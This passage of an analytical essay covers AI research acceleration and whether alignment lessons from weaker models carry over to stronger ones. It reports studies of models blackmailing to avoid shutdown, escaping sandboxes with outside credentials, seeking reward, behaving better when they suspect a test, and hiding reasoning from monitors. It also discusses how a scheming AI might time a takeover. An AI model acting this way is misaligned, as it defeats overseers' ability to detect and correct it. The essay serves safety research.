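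If progress had doubled in speed once and then stayed at that speed, a window of 24 months at the old pace would shrink to 12, almost the same as in the accelerating case. Halving the four-month doubling time again would be wrong, though, because the Institute measured it after part of the speed-up had happened.

### Noticing late

Experts have been slow to see the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that an estimate published with one of Anthropic's models six weeks before METR's assessment was "at least" 1.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder.

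Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the acceleration of research, meant to trigger precautions while there is still time to take them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so if the models had crossed the threshold, outsiders learned of it nearly four months after it happened, or about one doubling at the current pace.

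At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised a similar concern in a letter to Burnham, which Downing Street published the next day. Burnham then warned that AI could improve faster than people can control it, citing the Institute's finding that AI's contribution to its own improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Reuters story. The Institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported. The Institute's *Technical primer*, released at the same time, says that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. Problems with measuring what models can do also delay the work on risks and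 safeguards.

### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

The last row of the table assumes that every doubling comes faster than the one before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out under what conditions that could continue without more staff or chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose a developer makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. This affects the search for the next improvement in two ways. Past discoveries may make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find. And better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which is a better researcher. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects together raise the rate at which improvements arrive by more than 1%. In symbols, the condition is *a* + *bc* > 1, where

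- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of improvement that comes directly from 1% better algorithms;
- *b* is the percentage change in that rate from 1% more capable AI;
- *c* is the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms.

If *a* is 0.4, for example, the loop through AI has to contribute more than 0.6. In ordinary industries, which lack that loop, *a* is well below 1, and steady progress requires a growing number of researchers.

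Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if one more point on a standard capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the loop was not yet strong enough, but they see evidence that the gain has been rising. METR's later finding gives reason to suspect that 9% is already out of date. Even below the 15% threshold, doubling times can keep getting shorter as long as developers keep adding chips.

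The acceleration might also be temporary. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, it can improve only twofold, and then the parts AI cannot improve limit progress again. Suppose the doublings in the illustration shorten for the first three steps and then go back to four months each. The window is then 20.8 months instead of 11.8. But the two cases are identical for almost nine months, so a government that waits to find out which one it is in will have only about three months left if the acceleration continues.

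Slow institutions could delay AI as well as fail to control it. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even after the technical condition holds, and that people might keep doing research that AI could do. How much safety this adds depends on which activities are delayed. The loop needs only what the paper calls narrow capabilities, those useful for improving algorithms, so slow adoption in hospitals and most other workplaces does little to weaken it. Only constraints on the laboratories, or on their supply of chips, electricity and money, would give more time to respond.

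### Adaptation buffers

When a danger comes from many people having a capability, the time to respond also depends on how quickly the capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced systems and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Suppose one company's model is the first that can find certain flaws in hospital software. While only that company and its partners have such a model, they can help hospitals fix the flaws. The buffer ends when criminals can get an equally good model. Toner argues that nobody can stop capabilities from spreading for long, because they become cheaper to reproduce, so society should use the buffer to make itself harder to hurt.

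Falling training costs set a rough limit on how long a buffer can last. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three to ten each year. If computing prices stayed constant, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million after about two years at the slower rate, or one year at the faster rate. The buffer would be half as long if AI doubled the pace of these improvements.

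Open models can end it sooner. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and remove their safeguards. If open models trailed the best closed ones by six months, for example, defenders would have six months after the best models gained an ability, or less if the company was slow to notice or disclose it. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not enough for either of the government responses in the illustration. Most of what a country does in such a buffer therefore has to be something it already knows how to do, and much depends on how much AI labour goes into defence.

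The buffer before everyone else catches up, however long, does not protect against the company that has the capability first, or against that company's AI.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue formally in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speed can also reduce risk. They point out that earlier work often treated stagnation as perfectly safe, but it isn't safe if a risky technology already exists. A world that stopped developing today would keep its nuclear weapons and face some risk from them every year.

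Faster growth may lower the total risk of catastrophe for two reasons. First, it can shorten the time spent at a dangerous level of technology. If that level carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, spending ten years there carries a total risk of about 9.6%, while spending five carries about 4.9%. Second, growth makes people richer. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that as people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and the future they stand to lose becomes more valuable, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Under broad conditions, the yearly risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern the paper calls an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth may raise the risk in the short run, but it brings the safer period sooner. The paper finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above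 zero and may easily be high.

The wealth argument depends on policy being optimal, or at least good. Someone must be able to trade consumption for safety, and must do so when it is worthwhile. An early version by Aschenbrenner alone identified an exception in which an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable, because risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns. One commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that wealth may not be what matters, because states build dangerous weapons out of fear of being conquered and can be just as afraid when they are rich.

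For AI, I would add that the acceleration under way is of a different kind from the one in the argument.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which everything, including safety technology, speeds up together. But AI is currently speeding up AI research far more than courts, hospitals or treaties. The wealth meant to pay for safety would mostly arrive after AI had spread through the economy, which may be too late. Their model also assumes a planner who always chooses the best policy, with no 13.5-month delay.

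The argument that faster progress shortens exposure to risk is also weaker for AI, because much of the risk may come from each new system rather than from each year. Suppose that each of six new generations has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 26% whether the six generations take two years or twenty. If hurrying leaves less time for testing and raises the chance to 8% per generation, the total rises to about 39%. Speed would still reduce the risks that accumulate with time, such as nuclear war or the theft of a dangerous model that already exists. Whether speed helps on balance depends on how large those risks are compared with the risk that hurrying adds to each generation.

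## The argument over whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

Extra time between generations of AI makes people safer only if what they learn from one generation still holds for the next. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody can count on this for the lessons that matter most. They expand on the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website. "Before" is the period when no AI could kill everyone even if it tried, and "After" is the period when some AI, or group of AIs, could.

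The argument has four steps:

1. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only on AI that could not defeat humanity. If the methods fail on stronger AI, there may be nobody left to learn from the failure.
2. The methods must nevertheless work on AI that could defeat humanity.
3. The AI sees different options in the two periods. Before, it has no realistic chance of taking over. After, it can see a way to succeed.
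4. Anyone who infers from tests Before that AI will behave well After is therefore relying on a theory of how minds change in between. Nobody can test that theory in the conditions that matter without staking everyone's life on the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on lessons from weaker AI to considering a co-worker, Bob, for dictator of a country, and first trying him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well in the town, where people are watching him and can beat him up or refuse him the real job. He also never gets the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. An ambitious Bob with a little patience would behave as well in the town as a decent Bob would.

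Developers could make the test more realistic by convincing a weaker AI that it has a chance to take over, then training it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI that is easy enough to fool. An AI that has only heard about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Reading the AI's thoughts might help more, but researchers would still need a theory of which thoughts in the laboratory correspond to a real decision to seize power. The AI's thinking may also change a great deal as it becomes more capable or builds successors.

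Even very good theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries but gives wrong answers near the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, and destruction for failing. A regulator could have saved the planet only by refusing permission because of a tiny unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, despite the theory's many successful predictions. But engineers used the same mechanics to send astronauts to the Moon, where nobody had been before. New conditions break a theory only if they differ in some way that matters to it. For AI, the difference most likely to matter is that taking over has become a real option.

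### Why continuous progress leaves the gap in place

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, argues roughly that if capabilities grow smoothly, there is no gap to cross (*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap lies between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if many small steps lead across that gap, methods that developers have tested on one side still have to work on the other.

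Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), gives historical examples in which continuity did not prevent failure. In 1940 the German army entered France one battalion after another, but France could not study the first battalion and rebuild its fortifications before the next one arrived. The Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft, also travelled continuously, but NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had slowly leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months of leakage in zero gravity.

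A commenter on Barak's post describes how smooth progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it believes the chance is 23%. It then looks harmless for 22 days. If developers can trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, they can provoke an attempt on day 18, but that attempt has an 18% chance of success. If the AI waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick provokes an attempt with a 94% chance of success. Developers would probably not know the AI's threshold or be able to measure its estimate with much confidence.

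How long a misaligned AI would wait before attempting a takeover depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. If it expects developers to replace it next month with a model that has different goals, even a 10% chance of success may look worth taking, and people may get a warning from a failed attempt. If it expects its successors to share its goals, it can leave the takeover to them. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt therefore asked Barak whether his view would change if all *scheming* AIs (those that behave well in order to gain the power to pursue hidden goals later) were allies.

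### What makes a try "first" and "critical"

Yudkowsky's usual slogan is that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) separates several ideas that the slogan combines. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try in one sense, because a person who swallows deadly poison cannot learn from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Avoiding any kind of accident forever means avoiding it the first time and every later time. People sometimes get hard things right on the first try, as they did when they landed on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

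We can therefore infer little about the odds from the slogan. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Germany also had only one shot at getting past the French defences, and it succeeded. To show that failure is likely, pessimists must also argue that low-stakes work with AI will not teach people enough. One possible reason, which Carlsmith considers particularly important, is that AIs may actively work against attempts to learn their motives.

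Another commenter in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay suggests treating "critical" and "first" separately. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is more of a first try the more it differs from all the earlier ones. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the space station hardly counts as one, even with a new crew.

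The commenter expects the decisive AI to be more like the first rocket, for three reasons. Developers tend to combine many design changes after testing them only on a small scale. The AI may be able to tell whether it is being tested. Once a vast number of copies are working and debating together, they may encounter arguments that change their minds. The commenter compares this to the difference between running a car in a workshop for a day and driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow.

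There may also be several critical tries. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower humanity:

- One AI could do it alone. He thinks people should try to prevent this from ever becoming possible, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system.
- Several AIs could do it by cooperating. This is harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others.
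- Many AIs could do it without any agreement, if they all sought power within a short time, for instance because a war had given each of them an opportunity.
- Many AIs could do it without any agreement over a long time, if people failed to contain each one.

People have the best chance to learn from AIs' attempts to escape or take over when those attempts are spread over a long time, because the early ones are real attempts rather than tests. If one AI escapes from a laboratory and another escapes six months later, people have half a year to recover and prepare for the second escape. But if one AI can take over alone, its first real attempt may succeed and leave people no chance to prepare for another.

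### Training that keeps pace

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but argues that people can learn about alignment before it. He points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and standards for understanding AI systems that they cannot yet meet.

He also rejects the idea that developers will align a weak AI once and then hope its good behaviour survives a huge increase in intelligence. Developers can keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, so each round of training has to hold only until the next one. He compares this to breeding animals. If people were bred for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme, he thinks the method would plausibly work until people were far more capable than they are now.

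Training also makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities. Developers select for impressive work, so before any AI can design revolutionary technology, they will have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive. But an AI can do impressive work while hiding its motives. Christiano concedes that beyond some level of capability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because performing well is how an AI keeps its influence. His reply to Yudkowsky is therefore stronger for abilities than for motives. He also thinks the lack of decisive feedback makes the institutional problem vastly harder, because companies can press ahead without having solved alignment, even if it has less effect on the science.

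Yudkowsky says he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems. He questions whether they will learn enough. One commenter who agrees with him argues that if a painter wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent, telling the painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question. Greenblatt replies that the disagreement is then about how much carries over and under what conditions, and that Yudkowsky's historical examples cannot settle it.

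Sam Marks, another safety researcher, expects work with weaker AIs to reduce the risk substantially. He thinks its value depends on how long people have with those AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar the AIs are to the dangerous ones in the ways that matter. People disagree most about that similarity.

### Would bad tendencies show early?

Barak pictures a sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last and each in real use. Developers only have to learn from the existing models how to handle the next one, rather than get from the first to the last in one step. If the models were developing a tendency to act covertly for their own ends, he expects that it would grow or shrink gradually, if it changed at all, and would be visible long before any of them could take over.

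Barak says there would be many Bobs, starting as interns and working up to mayor, governor and beyond. To escape notice, every one would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. The models would also come from several companies and run in many copies, so some might be caught even if every copy judged correctly whether an escape was worth attempting. Barak does not expect things to go well by default, but he expects that if people fail, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

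This argument depends heavily on whether mistakes are independent. Suppose 70% of candidates are decent, and an ambitious one has a 10% chance of giving himself away in any one job. If Bob does one job without incident, the probability that he is decent rises only from 70% to 72%. If he does twenty without incident, and the chance of a slip is independent each time, it rises to 95%. But if one in ten ambitious candidates gives himself away every time and the others never do, twenty jobs provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 72%.

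Greenblatt describes a case in which the slips would not be independent. Suppose every scheming AI above capability level X can reliably avoid detection, and AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they can catch may also be unlike those they can't, because the ones they can catch are worse at hiding. Just below X, researchers would miss many schemers, so they could not easily tell whether a method had removed the scheming or only made it harder to detect. Greenblatt calls this example relatively pessimistic. He thinks people will probably get to study schemers in advance, but that this could easily go badly, especially if AI research is accelerating.

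Fixing visible failures can also hide the problem. Suppose a hundred developers each catch a model cheating and retrain it until it passes their test. The retraining removes the motive to cheat in eighty models, but teaches the other twenty to cheat only where the test can't detect it. All hundred now pass, so the test can't show which twenty are still dangerous. Barak acknowledges that people might explain away a growing series of failures. The more worrying possibility is that they respond to every failure and believe, with good evidence, that the problem is shrinking.

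Kokotajlo agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous. But he thinks it will be too fast for people to catch an AI that has taken over its company's data centre, or talked the company's leaders into trusting it, before another AI succeeds. If he expected such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs of that power. How long people have to respond therefore affects what they can learn as well as what they can do.

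Barak also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares's view is anti-empirical, because they can dismiss any success with today's AI as coming from Before. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Yudkowsky (2016) had already worried that nobody would be able to test his disagreement with Christiano before the critical stage. A theory that is hard to test in time may still be true, but it does not deserve great confidence merely because nobody can refute it.

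At least one of Barak's critics named evidence that would change his expectations. Models would have to fail almost none of the safety tests within their abilities, which would mean that they practically never lied in their reasoning or deleted a user's code. Alternatively, people would have to understand completely how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. He added that even this would probably not change his overall view.

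### One generation at a time

In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Clymer (2025) tries to break the leap from weaker to much smarter AI into manageable steps. People would align AI about as capable as themselves, that AI would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so that no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

One objection is that this only divides one large gap into many small ones. Clymer replies that the effort available for checking AI systems grows as the systems become more capable. For instance, suppose developers trust an AI with research projects that take a person twelve months, and want one they can trust with twenty-four-month projects. Many copies of the first AI could work together to grade a single long project. Or they could ask the new AI to forecast past events whose outcomes they know but it does not, which would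 let them grade work they could not do themselves.

Clymer also thinks the first AI in the chain needs to meet only a modest standard. An AI would pass his more demanding "god emperor test" if it would still keep democratic institutions in charge after being given absolute power. Most people would fail that test, but an AI that does research only has to follow instructions on projects similar to those it trained on. To betray its developers, it would have to break instructions in a familiar kind of work, whereas Bob faces a choice in the capital that he never faced in the town.

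Critics in the comments reply that Clymer assumes much of what he needs to prove. One points out that Anthropic's model Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take a person an hour. People can check automatically whether a model has tampered with a programming test, but it is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or better at escaping oversight. Even if an AI research assistant is doing familiar work, it may notice that the work now gives it a way to take over. Clymer acknowledges that such an AI could seize power and relies on its habit of following instructions to stop it, which Yudkowsky and Soares would call a lesson from Before.

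Small steps also help only if the errors don't add up. If each generation has a 3% chance of producing a misaligned successor, and no later generation repairs the damage, twenty hand-offs have about a 54% chance of all succeeding. If the risk starts at 3% but falls by a fifth with every generation, because each is better at checking the next, the chance is about 86%. Clymer's argument therefore holds only if checking improves faster than the problem gets harder and the first few hand-offs, where the risk is highest, go well.

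### The crux

Both sides accept that some AI, or group of AIs, will be the first that could take over, and that people can learn something before then. They disagree about how close a misaligned AI would get to that point before its misalignment stopped being visible. On the way, it may pass through a stage when it is similar enough to a dangerous system for people to learn useful lessons from it, but still too clumsy to hide its aims. If this stage lasts for several generations, and developers use it to change the AI's motives rather than just the behaviour they can see, the lessons have a good chance of carrying over. If AI learns to hide its aims early, or the stage passes within weeks, the evidence will look reassuring until it is too late to use. Smooth capability curves and lost space probes cannot show how long the stage will last, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments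 on actual models.

### Which lessons should carry over

People will learn many things from weaker AI besides whether it is trustworthy. Lessons that depend less on the AI's goals and on what it expects to get away with should transfer better to stronger systems.

Engineering practice should transfer well. Developers learn to change one thing at a time, keep earlier versions they can return to, and release products in stages, which is good practice even for software that has no goals. The main danger is that an AI interferes with the tools for correcting it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends that developers give top priority to safeguards that let them catch and correct a misaligned model, even if they can't solve alignment. Yudkowsky's example of the Viking 1 lander on Mars shows how such a plan can fail. Its engineers had wisely made it possible to update the software by radio.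 In 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they could never send another. Developers should therefore be most careful with whatever they would need to fix later mistakes.

Security failures in weaker systems are a better guide to stronger ones than security successes are. If a weak AI finds a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment where developers test it), a stronger one could probably find it too, so closing the hole is useful. But a stronger AI might still escape from a sandbox that held the weak one. Measures that remove an opportunity entirely, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, should stay effective longer than measures that rely on the AI failing to notice something.

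Lessons about institutional routines carry over in part. A company can practise reporting incidents, a regulator can learn whom to call, and both will still employ people when dangerous AI arrives. But Yudkowsky observes that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, and this applies to companies as well as AIs. A company that has delayed a minor product by a week has not shown that it would delay its most valuable model by a year while a rival caught up. Institutions are more likely to follow their routines if the decision isn't left to people who would profit from ignoring them.

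Facts about training should transfer as long as developers keep using similar methods. One critic of Clymer recalls an early experiment in which people rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to only appear to hold the ball, because this was easier and the graders couldn't tell the difference. The experiment showed that training on human approval can reward convincing appearances. That lesson should apply to much larger systems, and researchers can check at each size whether the effect is growing. Christiano's and Barak's arguments are strongest for facts like these. A new method of building AI could make some of these facts obsolete. Barak replies that dangerous AI would then probably be further off, but another commenter objects that a breakthrough could come at any time.

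Findings about a weaker AI's motives are the least likely to hold for stronger systems, and the reassuring ones are the least reliable. An AI that never tries to copy itself to an outside computer may have no wish to, or it may not yet have had a good enough chance. An attempt would at least give its developers something to investigate. Alarming results can also mislead, though, because a weak model may misbehave out of confusion that a more capable one would not share.

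## What studies of real models show about lessons carrying over

Experiments can show whether a lesson carries over to new situations and new models, but they cannot yet show whether it carries over to contexts in which an AI that went rogue could succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls these contexts "dangerous inputs".

### Teaching reasons as well as refusals

The most encouraging experiments followed from tests in 2025, when Anthropic put models into fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

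*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that did not carry over to new uses. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of conversations. That was good enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models started using email and other tools by themselves.

The researchers then trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and compared how the copies handled three dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

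| Extra training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons, 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The set of advice was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of refusals but worked as well, although it looked much less like the test. In every conversation, a person had the dilemma and the AI helped them think it through. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Anthropic had Claude rewrite each one to fit the company's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

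Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

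Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents survived a further round of reinforcement learning. That round consisted of exercises in avoiding harm, so the experiment does not show that the benefits would survive long training for coding or research.

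These experiments are good evidence that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, and that teaching reasons helps. They are weaker evidence about future models, because the researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and warn that the methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that passes all of 300 independent scenarios could still fail in about 1% of similar situations.

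### From one model to the next

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

So a fix developed for one model can still work on later ones. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so the study provides little evidence about failures that first appear in a stronger model. Also, none of the larger models was in a position to take over.

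Anthropic's newer models misbehaved far less often than an earlier one in tests that Help Net Security reported in November 2026. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest model as better at coding and reasoning too, so more ability does not always bring more misbehaviour.

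Unlike the blackmail experiments, this comparison does not isolate a cause, because Anthropic may have changed many things between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The fall could come from better motives, training on similar sandboxes, or a greater tendency to behave well in tests.

Other safety results have been mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Developers who had studied only Opus 5's weaknesses would have focused partly on the wrong problems.

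Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic than the blackmail experiments might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but the team is unusually well placed to observe many such efforts. It also fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the obvious training worked badly and that the successful kind took a lot of trial and error.

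Oversight methods can also become less useful from one model to the next. Developers catch many problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers will still check the next generation's reasoning, but they may catch fewer problems that way.

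### What models learn from their graders

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated grader that scores the model's work. The model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, rather than what the developers intend. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It looks identical to the intended behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. The copies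 then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference the grader made grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The right-hand column is just as worrying, because someone who tested the model only where it expected a reward for honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made it more honest.

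The trend was similar for choices with no right answer, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the results changed much less. So training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whatever it had read recently.

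The study shows that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not how common it is in released models, which do receive safety training. The tests covered only coding environments, and the trend was stronger in some than in others.

The main worry about a dangerous system is how it will behave once the grader no longer matters. Højmark and colleagues point out that if a model behaves well only to earn approval, it has no reason to follow its developers' intentions when no grader is present. If it sought approval only for some other end, such as avoiding retraining, it would have no reason to keep earning it once nobody could retrain it. Correcting its mistakes may not help much, since each correction may only teach it what the grader rewards in that setting.

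*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it directly. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is as

change = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Imagine that a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each kind of attempt in proportion to its success. Average success is 44%, and the covariance between thinking about the grader and succeeding is 0.032. Dividing the covariance by average success gives the trait's increase in one round, about 7 percentage points. After ten rounds, the model thinks about its grader in about 94% of attempts. If it had never done so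 at the start, the trait could not have spread. In the paper's simulation of a simple learner, traits correlated with success likewise became more common, those correlated with failure became rarer, and absent traits stayed absent.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a related framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical toy model.

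A made-up example shows why. Suppose each round of training in an environment makes a habit suited to that environment 20% stronger, and makes the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards 10% stronger. If both start equal, then after 60 rounds in a single environment the habit is about 185 times as strong as the general strategy. If developers instead spread the 60 rounds evenly over 20 environments, training strengthens each habit for only three rounds but the general strategy for all 60, so the strategy ends up about 176 times as strong as any of the habits.

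Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that more varied safety training helped good behaviour to generalise. Both findings can be right. Varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. If graders never make mistakes, doing what the developers intend and seeking reward both work everywhere, so variety alone doesn't favour one over the other. Where graders do make mistakes, reward-seeking earns the higher score. Which strategy a model learns may therefore depend on how accurate the graders are, and grading accurately will get harder as models take on work that people struggle to check.

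The prediction about variety is still mostly theoretical. It gives developers a reason to look for reward-seeking in models with broad training, but not a reliable estimate of how much they will find.

### Why a better score is ambiguous

Anthropic's newest models are more likely than earlier ones to treat a situation as a test and to behave differently as a result (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This makes improvements like the one in the sandbox tests hard to interpret.

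Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20% of the test scenarios, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 24%. If a later version suspects a test in 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 3%, though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time everywhere would get the same result.

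A test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may break a rule because it believes that nothing in the scenario is real, when it would have kept the rule with real people involved. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often awareness occurs, but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

Experts with good access already disagree about how to explain one real case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people in nine of 43 runs of a British hacking test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute then compared it with other models, and both found it the most aggressive of those they tested. They disagree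 about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

If training is the explanation, people learned from a failure and the lesson carried over to the next models. If awareness is the explanation, they may have learned very little, and each new generation could look safer than the last without being safer. Test scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Evidence from ordinary use and from inside the models can help, but if a system is dangerous, finding out through ordinary use would be too late.

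### Low risk because of limited ability

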